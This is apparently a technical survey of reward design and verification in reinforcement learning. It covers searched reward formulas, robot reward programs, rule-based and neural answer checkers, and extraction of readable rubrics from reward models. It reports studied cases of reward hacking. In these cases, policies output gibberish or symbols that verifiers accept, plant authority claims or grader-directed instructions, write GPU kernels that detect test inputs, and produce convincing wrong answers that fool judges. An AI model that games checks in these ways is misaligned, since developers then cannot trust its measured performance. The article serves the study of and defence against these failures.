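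During an ALFWorld run, the proposer also learned to write far fewer long products, such as g₁(g₂ + 0.2)g₃, and mostly wrote weighted sums instead. Cheng and colleagues call such products unstable because a single check near zero brings the whole reward close to zero. In the run with published proposals, the average validation score rose from 44% to 87% in four steps, mainly because the proposer stopped writing expressions that failed to run or rewarded failure. The researchers note that a single validation score is much better at separating working expressions from failing ones than at ranking the working ones.

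This search requires a lot of training. On ALFWorld, the basic version trained 128 policies for 40 epochs (units of the training budget) each, or 5,120 epochs in total, to find a reward for a final run of 100 epochs. The full version needed 800 epochs of search and performed better. Both totals would grow with the size of the policy.

None of these comparisons includes a learned neural reward model. Cheng and colleagues left such models out because they need extra training and the outcome of each task can be checked directly. Their results show that a formula found by search can beat a plain average and a hand-designed rule, but not whether it would beat a neural model. A fair test could give a neural model the same checks, or the full text of each attempt, and choose among several versions by how well the policies trained with them succeed.

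### Reward programs for robots

Roboticists have used the same approach with longer programs, and they too have mostly compared readable rewards with one another. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the programs. Given the simulator's code and a description of the task, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards. After a policy had been trained on each, GPT-4 received the best program and a record of how the value of each term had changed during training, then wrote 16 more. Each run had five such rounds.

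On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Without the record of individual reward terms, the average score fell by 28.6% on one group of tasks. A reward made of named terms is thus easier for a language model to repair and for a person to read. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards. A few correlated negatively but trained much better policies, and selecting rewards for agreement with the experts would have excluded them.

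One of the published programs is for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. An early version rewarded the distance between the fingertips and the object, which encourages the hand to stay away, and a revision corrected this. The program also has a term called "angular velocity penalty," with a weight of 0.2:

penalty = e^(−5(speed − 0.5)) if speed is above 0.5, otherwise 0

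The penalty is close to 1 just above the limit, but only 0.08 at a speed of 1 and almost zero at 2. The hand therefore loses much more reward for slightly exceeding the limit than for greatly exceeding it, which isn't apparent from the term's name.

Choosing a reward by its policy's performance also depends on the success measure being right. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the automatic score with a person's written feedback while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The resulting policy ran a bit more slowly than the policy from Eureka's original reward, but more safely and steadily. A large majority of the 20 people who watched videos preferred it.

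A better reward can't help a policy that lacks the information it needs. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had a language model write both the reward and the code that determines what the policy observes. On two grid puzzles, evolving the reward alone led to success rates of 19% and 1%, compared with 99% and 85% for evolving both. On a task where a robot arm follows a moving point, the raw observations were sufficient, and evolving the reward alone had a higher success rate than evolving both (70% compared with 45%).

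The 45% average came from ten new policies that Jaswal and colleagues trained with the winning combination for the arm. During the search, the same combination had scored 67%, averaged over three training runs. The gap is another example of the winner's curse, in which noise can make the reward that a search selects look better than it is.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searches for reward programs that train a robot to move through a crowd of up to 20 people. Training a policy for every candidate is slow, so it screens candidates in three stages. The first stage trains no policies and only checks whether a reward ranks 1,000 recorded paths in roughly the right order, with success above progress and progress above collision. The second trains small policies for 8,000 steps, and the third trains full policies for 10 million steps. After each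 round, a language model revises the programs.

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Time spent intruding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD, another automated method | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

EvoNav had the most successes and the fewest collisions, and its search cost about $5, compared with $18 for CARD. Most of the improvement came from judging rewards by the policies trained with them. The reward from the first stage led to a success rate of 90.1%, barely above that of the hand-designed reward. Adding the second stage raised the rate to 92.9%.

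But the robot also spent nearly twice as much time in places where people were about to walk. When the simulated people behaved more predictably, this share almost tripled, from 3.1% to 8.9%. The language model was given this measure in the second and third stages, so missing information doesn't explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues treat success, collisions and timeouts as the main results and this intrusion as secondary, and the search seems to have improved the main results by allowing more intrusion. The simulated people also ignore the robot, whereas a real person might stop or step aside.

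Reading the code could catch other problems. The paper prints the program the search starts from, and that program's term for progress toward the goal doesn't use the goal's position. It subtracts the length of the robot's last step from the robot's earlier distance from its starting point, so the robot earns reward for being far from where it began, in any direction. A variable named for the robot's radius holds its vertical coordinate, which makes the tests for collisions and arrival wrong too. If the researchers ran this code, the search recovered from a faulty initial program.

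### Separating structure from constants

*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tests rewards without training a new policy. It uses a humanoid robot controller that has already learned many ways to move and handle boxes. To find a behavior for a new reward, the system uses the reward to score about 50,000 stored states, then averages the controller's internal representations of them, giving more weight to high-scoring states. This average selects one of the controller's existing behaviors, so testing a reward takes only a batch of simulated attempts.

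A reward program in InterEvolve has up to three stages, each with its own formula and a condition for moving on. A language model agent revises this structure by proposing several new programs, based on which requirements the robot failed and at which stage. An optimizer called CMA-ES then tunes each program's constants. It draws sets of constants from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them in simulation, and shifts the distribution toward those that worked best. PySR also tunes its constants with a numerical optimizer.

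After tuning, the best new program is tested against the current one from a separate set of starting positions. It replaces the current program only if it leads by more than the normal variation between runs. A fixed verifier, which the agent can't edit, determines whether each attempt succeeded.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight kinds of task, including carrying a box, tipping it over and pushing it around an obstacle.

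| Program | Success |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 8.0% |
| Written by a person, constants tuned | 18.0% |
| Agent's first program | 32.2% |
| Agent's first program, constants tuned | 34.6% |
| Revised by the agent, constants not tuned | 51.6% |
| Revised and tuned, one stage only | 44.7% |
| Revised and tuned, up to three stages | 86.5% |

Tuning added only 2.4 points to the agent's first program, because better constants can't repair a formula that rewards the wrong things. Combined with revision, it added 35 points. A good structure can fail at first because its constants are poor, and the search would discard it without tuning. The person's program had no rounds of revision, so the table doesn't show that agents write better rewards than people who can also learn from failed attempts.

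The program for lifting a box onto a table and letting go is short enough to read in full:

carrying: reward = 1.46 × height × contact + 0.44 × speed toward the table − 0.212 × speed

releasing: reward = 1.578 × (1 − contact) − 0.31 × speed − 1.961 × robot's speed

Contact is 1 when a hand touches the box and falls toward 0 as the hand gets farther away. Height rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around 0.85 meters. The program moves to the release stage when the box is within about 0.2 meters of its target. A box held at 0.95 meters earns about 1.29 from the first term, but a box at the same height and a meter from the nearest hand earns less than 0.01, so the robot gains almost nothing by throwing it. Cheng and colleagues call this kind of product unstable, but here the term is safe because one factor can cancel the other.

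Readable constants can still be too specific to one object. Xu and colleagues developed these programs with one large box, then ran them unchanged on two other boxes and a suitcase, all of which the controller had handled before. Average success fell from 86.5% to between 36% and 59%. Success at pushing a box to a mark fell from 100% to at most 25%, even after the researchers adjusted the program for the object's height. Adapting most of the programs to each object by hand raised the averages to between 79% and 89%.

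## Rule-based and neural checkers under reinforcement learning

The searches for reward expressions all needed a reliable check of whether a policy had succeeded. In mathematics and coding, developers often use such a check as the reward itself. A rule-based verifier compares a final answer with the known one or runs a program against tests. A neural verifier is a language model that judges the answer. Researchers have heavily optimized policies against both kinds, and these experiments give the best evidence on how each one fails.

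### Why DeepSeek relied on rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic with a very simple reward:

reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy term checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem, given in a marked box, matches the known answer, or whether a program passes a set of tests. The format term checks that the model's reasoning is between the required tags. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model's success rate on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. They did not use neural reward models in this training because they had seen policies exploit such models at large scale, and because retraining the reward models in response would have taken a lot of computation.

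R1 also had to learn to be helpful in conversation, where no rule could judge the replies, so DeepSeek trained a neural reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies, keeping the better and worse replies similar in length. When a policy trained against this model, the reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. This limited use still seems to have helped, since R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat replies, rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during that stage.

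The example doesn't show whether rules or neural networks check answers better, because DeepSeek didn't design its helpfulness model to measure programming ability. A neural verifier has the narrower task of classifying answers as correct or incorrect.

Simple rules can also have drawbacks. R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

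### Correct answers that rules reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of verifier directly. The team, which is not the one behind PAJAMA, collected 8,000 solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each one by comparing it with the known answer. People agreed closely with these labels on a sample of 1,000 solutions, including some from a science dataset.

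They then tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on solutions from a strong open reasoning model. When the rules accepted an answer, it was correct at least about 99% of the time. But the rules rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the known answer was π/4. The table shows the share of correct answers each verifier rejected.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
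|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The paper's headline figure, that rules reject 14% of correct answers, matches the average for Verl on the four mathematics datasets. Verl mostly compares character strings. The other two verifiers can interpret mathematical notation and reject 7% to 8% of correct answers on average. Rejections also become more common as policies improve, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms.

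Neural verifiers recognized many of the correct answers that the rules had missed. Huang and colleagues tested them only on solutions that the Hugging Face rules had not accepted. A general language model with 1.5 billion parameters recognized 49% of the correct answers among these solutions, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. General-verifier, a model of the same size trained to check answers, recognized 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

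*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared language models trained with rule-based and neural verifiers and found that a strong neural verifier became highly important when answers were harder to verify. A rule can easily compare two integers, but it may not detect that two long expressions are equivalent.

### When the more accurate verifier fails

For training, Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker by applying the Hugging Face rules first and having a neural verifier recheck any answer the rules rejected. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. In the table, the second column shows the share of correct DeepScaleR answers that each checker accepted before training. The other columns show the policy's test scores after training on each dataset. Before training, the policy scored 41.0% on the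 mathematics tests and 36.4% on the science test.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 93.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules and a general language model | 96.8% | 57.3% | – | – |
| Rules and a fine-tuned version of that model | 97.3% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Rules and general-verifier | 98.7% | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

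Adding the general language model improved the policy by 2.3 points. Fine-tuning that model on about 20,000 verification examples made it more accurate but led to a worse policy. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, which the verifier often accepted. The mathematics scores come from the best point in each run, so they do not reflect the collapse that followed. On the science data, exploitation began after about 200 steps, and the policy finished slightly below its starting level.

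The rules couldn't prevent this because every answer they rejected went to the neural verifier, whose decision was final. A hybrid of this kind accepts an answer if either part does, so it has the false acceptances of both.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems, including empty symbols, claims of authority and instructions addressed to the grader. The fine-tuned verifier accepted claims of authority on 35% of problems, up from 22% before fine-tuning. Larger models usually accepted fewer fake answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, while the version specialized for mathematics accepted 12.0%.

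xVerify, a verifier trained to give its verdict directly without writing out any reasoning, was much more robust. Even the version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted at most 0.4% of the fakes in the six main categories. The researchers suggest that an answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning toward the wrong verdict, and xVerify has no such reasoning to steer. When they trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for the one trained on rules alone.

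This result weakens the case for avoiding neural verifiers altogether. But the xVerify run lasted about 550 steps with a 7-billion-parameter policy, while DeepSeek trained the much larger R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. A stronger policy trained for longer might still find a weakness in the verifier.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Rules that check code rarely reject a correct program because of its form, but they can pass a wrong program if the tests don't cover the case it gets wrong. That program then passes every time, so the error doesn't average out over training as random noise would.

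In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect after fixing the main hypotheses and analyses in advance. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per problem. Zhang trained two groups of policies on the same 250 tasks. The groups differed only in their reward, which came from the original tests for one and only the extra tests for the other. Each group had five 400-step runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhang scored both groups on new problems using the extra tests.

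Policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward but did only 0.20 points worse on the new problems. The 90% confidence interval for this difference, −0.42 to 0.74, rules out the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had chosen in advance as the limit for a harmless effect. The weak original tests therefore inflated the policies' reward but did little harm to what they learned.

The policies also didn't get better at exploiting the reward tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about the same at the end of training as at the start. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although a modest increase could have gone undetected for one of them. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so Zhang concludes that the reward tests failed to catch existing errors rather than causing the models to learn new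 ones.

GRPO helps explain this. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. But in about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only those programs. A more capable policy might learn to exploit such cases. The models were small and the problems short, so the result may not hold for large models.

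The stricter tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input that the task didn't allow or ran out of time. Earlier versions of the audit put the share of wrong programs at 69% and then 60%, but it fell as Zhang identified more faulty tests.

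### Shortcuts in code from stronger models

More capable models can write programs that depend on a particular flaw in the tests. KernelBench has 250 problems that ask for GPU kernels, which are low-level programs that run on graphics cards. It measures how much faster the kernels are than PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on it, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, without training them on the benchmark. The results therefore show that capable models can exploit tests without further optimization.

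The standard tests use random inputs between 0 and 1. One kernel skipped the computation when its input had the dimensions used in the test, which gave the right result only because no input was negative. It appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. It did the computation properly for every other input size, so tests with new sizes wouldn't have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues kept the size fixed and required each kernel to work on the original inputs and on the same inputs tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs reversed.

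These tests and a more realistic setting for PyTorch reduced the best model's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the PyTorch setting. The new tests alone affected 11.6% of the problems, and some of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as computing the variance in a way that loses accuracy when the inputs are large.

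Even then, a few exploits survived. Two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. Human reviewers judged four of these to be exploits and two to be legitimate. The researchers eliminated the four exploits by requesting new kernels without revealing the test inputs or their dimensions. There may have been more than four, since the count would miss any exploit that only one model flagged.

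### Wrong answers that convince a judge

The neural verifiers above could compare each answer with a known one. Some developers instead train on problems without known answers and ask a language model whether a solution looks right. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using Qwen3-4B on grade-school word problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them itself. Training then made the answers it accepted more likely than those it rejected. Zhou limited the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and used the known answers only to measure the results.

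After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers, up from 71.6%, while the share that were correct fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known answers, the judge's acceptance rate wasn't inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points. Since the training method was the same, the choice of reward caused the problem.

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy has a simple formula:

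gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

In one run, the trained policy was right about 20% of the time, and the judge accepted 90.6% of its wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of its correct ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy was therefore 0.8 × 0.906 − 0.2 × 0.035, or about 72 percentage points. This gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, so policies that make many mistakes have the most room to exploit a judge. When the models could reason normally, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The judge was still unreliable, accepting 54% of the wrong answers in one of these tests.

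The policy's accepted answers were neatly presented and on average shorter than before, but their arithmetic was wrong, whereas the errors in the experiments by Huang and colleagues were symbols and gibberish. Judges that were not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92% of them, up from 76%, and Qwen3-14B accepted 77%, up from 57%.

When Gemma 3 12B was both policy and judge, exploitation inflated its acceptance rate in three of five runs. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

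### Which flaw a policy finds first

Many verifiers accept some kinds of fake answer, but a policy can learn to use one only if it sometimes produces it. The general language model in the experiment by Huang and colleagues accepted many fakes, yet the policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = how often the policy writes the fake × how often the judge accepts it

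Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. If 1% of them are one kind of fake and the judge accepts 90% of those, that fake earns about 2.3 rewards per step. If 4% are another kind and the judge accepts 40% of those, that fake earns about 4.1. The policy should learn the second kind first, even though the judge rejects it much more often.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of fake answer and seven judges. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760 attempts), so they first fine-tuned it to write each kind at a chosen rate. The policy exploited a kind of fake answer in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the kind the judge accepted most often in only six and the kind the policy wrote most often in only two.

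The same quantity explains the damage from fine-tuning the verifier. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the fine-tuned verifier also accepted a single symbol as the answer to 63% of problems, up from 13%. On difficult problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one.

Exploitation occurred only on difficult problems. In a group of eight attempts of which the judge accepts a share q, GRPO gives each accepted attempt an advantage of

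√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 20% of attempts on difficult problems, which gives an accepted attempt an advantage of 1.87. They accepted about 64% of attempts on easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.70. A fake answer that the judge accepts therefore changes the policy much more on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

These runs are an artificial test of how exploitation starts, because the researchers taught the policy the fakes in advance. In most of them, fakes replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The prediction also held in six further runs where fakes replaced only 3% to 3.8%. The researchers knew what to look for in all of these experiments, but a larger policy might invent fakes that nobody anticipated.

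### What a reader can find before training

Some flaws in rules are easy to see. Anyone who knows that Verl mostly compares strings can predict that it will reject 45° when the known answer is π/4, and anyone who reads the KernelBench tests can see that they never use a negative number.

A reader can also find flaws in a task that no test would reveal. In one KernelBench problem, one step limits every value to at most zero and the next limits it to at least zero, so the correct output is always zero. A program that returns zeros without computing anything is correct for every input and appears extremely fast. Zhang and colleagues found three such problems and removed them.

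It is much harder to look at three tests and tell which wrong programs will pass them. To find out, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each MBPP task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check took little compute and predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false passes. But training later revealed leaks in 74 tasks that the check had marked as clean.

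Language models can help by reading the programs. In another test by Zhang, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated programs without running them. It rated a correct program above a wrong one about 89% of the time when a small model had written them, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. The two sets contained different programs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that reviewing code becomes harder as the policy gets stronger.

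Nobody can find a neural verifier's flaws by reading its weights, so developers have to test it with fake answers. Choosing a newer model doesn't guarantee that it will reject them. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted a single symbol as the answer to 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B almost never accepted any of the fake answers.

### Whether repairs last

A fix to a rule-based checker keeps working however long training lasts. If a developer adds a test that a wrong program fails, that program will fail every time, and a rule that converts degrees to radians will continue to do so. But correct answers can take an unlimited number of forms, and a new test may be wrong, as many of the MBPP+ tests were.

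Zhang and colleagues warn that if a model learns which hidden tests it failed and can try again, it may adjust its program to pass those tests without fixing the underlying mistake. Reinforcement learning gives a policy many such attempts, although usually with less detailed feedback.

Blocking one kind of fake answer often fails to stop a policy from exploiting a neural verifier. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one kind of fake. In two runs, the rule blocked the fake that the verifier accepted most often, but the policy had been using a different one and exploited it again. In the other two, the rule blocked the fake that the policy had exploited first, and the policy switched to another. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. Retraining the verifier is riskier than adding a rule, because it can change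 the verdict on any answer.

Changing how the verifier works has been more effective. xVerify resisted every kind of fake in these tests without a separate rule against each one.

### Combining checkers

Requiring several judges to agree works poorly as a defense when they make the same mistakes. Zhou tried accepting an answer only if models from three different families all accepted it. Before training, they jointly accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected if their errors had been independent. After the policy had trained against just one of them, they jointly accepted 55%.

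Using all three judges as the reward taught the policy to satisfy them together. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in training, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer as part of checking it, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though the policy's answer was visible in both cases. The policy's answer had evidently been influencing the judge's calculation.

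This method makes the neural judge work much like a rule-based verifier, since the language model supplies a reference answer and the judge accepts only answers that match it. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so a judge that solves 93% of the problems should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. Zhou also used this check as the training reward, with the policy's answer hidden from the judge. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The check prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

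The judge must also be able to solve the problem. In a coding test, Zhou used judges to choose among 16 programs per problem and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the rate at which the chosen programs passed hidden tests. When the judge first committed to its own solution, this gap fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Essays and advice have no single answer for the judge to commit to, so Zhou suggests having it commit to a list of criteria instead, but leaves that for future work.

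## Translating a trained neural reward model into readable form

Neural reward models for chat replies are as opaque as neural verifiers, but developers keep using them because the models have learned from far more human judgments than anyone could turn into rules. One compromise is to keep the trained model and extract a readable account of what it rewards. How much a person can learn from the account depends on how closely it matches the model.

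### Rewriting a reward into an equivalent one

An early version of the idea aimed for an exact match. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, replaced a learned reward function with a simpler one that ranks all policies in the same order. They relied on a known result called potential shaping:

new reward = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With γ = 0.9, moving from a state where Φ is 2 to one where it is 3 adds 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 to the reward. Over a whole episode, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Jenner and Gleave searched for the Φ that made the new reward zero almost everywhere, or smooth over time, then plotted the result.

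In a 10 × 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave disguised a reward of 1 for reaching a corner by adding shaping terms, some of them random. The method recovered something close to the original reward. Rewards learned from simulated preferences in the grid stayed noisy and hard to understand. In mountain car, where a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise. Because the method had removed the shaping terms from known rewards so cleanly, Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned reward.

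Reward shaping does little to make a chatbot's reward model easier to read. If a policy gets one score for a whole reply, shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, so the comparison between two replies to the same prompt stays as complicated as before. A readable account of a chat reward model therefore usually has to be an approximation.

### How ARGO finds a rubric

OpenAI researchers presented an approximation in ordinary English in March 2026. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which trains a language model to write rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. A second language model, the judge, reads a rubric and two replies to the same prompt, then estimates the probability that the first reply is better. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimizes

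average over pairs of KL(reward model's probability ‖ judge's probability)

Suppose the reward model gives the first reply a 90% chance of being better and the judge gives it 60%. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the reward model gives 55% and the judge 45%, they choose different replies, but the divergence is only 0.02. The search can therefore reduce the divergence much more by matching the reward model's confident preferences than by matching its near-ties.

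Training repeats four steps:

1. The writer drafts a batch of rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of training pairs, and its average agreement with the reward model becomes the rubric's score.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to reflect what worked and what didn't.

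The rubrics changed a great deal over 1,000 steps of one run. Early ones contained overrides, such as capping the overall score at 3 for any reply with an invented citation. Rubrics from the middle of the run weighted each criterion, including 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. After about step 600, most of the overrides and weights disappeared. Agreement on new pairs rose sharply twice, at roughly the points where the style changed. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the better generalization to the simpler scoring, since the judge could easily misapply the complicated rules.

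The simpler rubrics also leave more decisions to the judge. If a rubric has weights, a reader can recompute the total from the judge's grades, but otherwise there is no way to work out how the judge balances accuracy against tone. An ARGO rubric also needs a neural model to interpret it, whereas PAJAMA's programs run without one. The search fits the rubric's wording to one fixed judge, so another model might apply the same rubric differently.

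### What the rubrics brought to light

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on two groups of raters. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

The rubrics for population A put relevance and concrete results, such as working code or a list of names, ahead of accuracy. One describes concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." It also lists a preference for replies that confidently confirm the user's premise, and a possible penalty for too much caution. The rubrics for population B emphasize following instructions exactly, avoiding invented details and keeping refusals short. They penalize menus of options and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

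A developer could act on this before training a policy. Optimizing hard for population A's preferences might produce a chatbot that agrees with users and states errors confidently, which the researchers compare to the sycophancy OpenAI had already seen in GPT-4o. But the two groups also judged different prompts and replies, so the raters' values don't fully explain the difference between the rubrics.

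Another test used a reward model for web pages, trained on people's comparisons of how pages looked. The extracted rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model gave the higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons. Anyone who knew how the raters had compared the pages might have guessed this, but a developer who inherits a reward model may not know how it was trained. The researchers suggest adding a separate reward for functionality.

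### What a 76% match leaves out

On population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' raw labels. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model averages out much of the noise in individual judgments and so gives the search a cleaner target. The choice of test labels may also explain part of the gap. They don't specify which labels they used to score the rubrics here, but their main results measure agreement with the reward model. If they did the same in this comparison, the first set had an advantage because it was fitted and tested on labels from the same source.

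A capable judge would do better than chance without a rubric. OpenAI's post gives no figure for such a judge, so the rubric's contribution is unknown and could be small. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar search, which evolved a rubric to match whether AI agents had really completed their tasks. A judge using the evolved rubric agreed with the actual outcomes more than a generic judge did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). The rubric did make the judge less likely to credit fluent failures.

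The judge and the reward model still disagree on about a quarter of the pairs. Some of these are probably near-ties, which matter little. In others, the reward model's preference may be a mistake that no sensible criterion would reproduce, and an auditor wants to find these cases.

A search that maximizes average agreement on ordinary pairs may also leave a rare flaw out of the rubric. Suppose a reward model favors invented quotations, and this decides its choice in one pair out of 100. Adding the flaw to the rubric can raise agreement by at most one percentage point, which the search might not distinguish from noise. But a policy trained on the reward model could put an invented quotation in every reply.

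In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) looked for features that a reward model scores highly but a strong language model rates poorly. Their system proposes a feature, has other models edit replies to add or remove it, and measures how the score changes. It keeps the most promising features and tries variations on them. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which was then first on RewardBench 2, and found that it often gave higher scores to replies with three spaces between words. The search had started with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, then moved to doubled words and then to extra spacing.

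Adding details about events that never happened raised a reply's score from the same reward model by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference means a 93% chance that the altered reply is preferred. The language model preferred the altered reply only 16% of the time.

Some preferences appeared only with certain prompts. Skywork-V2-8B strongly favored lists in how-to guides but not in general. ARGO produces one rubric for a whole domain, which could hide such a preference by averaging across prompts. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding criteria that depend on the prompt.

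Targeted searches also miss some biases. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, their system was best at proposing the right feature when a moderate share of the sampled replies had it. They also note that a policy may never learn to exploit an odd preference, such as one for triple spacing, if its replies rarely have that feature. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that policies first exploit flaws they already tend to trigger.

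### Predicting a choice without explaining it

A description may correctly predict a reward model's choices but be wrong about the reason for them. If detailed replies also tend to be long, a rubric that rewards detail can predict the choices of a reward model that responds only to length. Researchers can test which property matters by changing detail or length while keeping the other fixed, then checking whether the score changes.

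*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to explanations of individual choices. The researchers trained an explainer, a language model that reads two replies, is told which scored higher, and names behaviors that might account for the difference. Another model then added each behavior to the lower-scoring reply and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The researchers used the results to train the explainer to favor behaviors that raised the score when added and lowered it when removed. The table compares this explainer, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o, which had no such training.

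| Reward model | Explainer | Choice predicted correctly | Adding the behavior raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Both edits worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | GPT-4o | 75% | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| FsfairX | Trained | 92% | 65% | 59% | 48% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | GPT-4o | 79% | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | Trained | 86% | 59% | 52% | 41% |
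| RM-Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | 77% | 49% | 47% | 38% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Trained | 87% | 56% | 53% | 43% |

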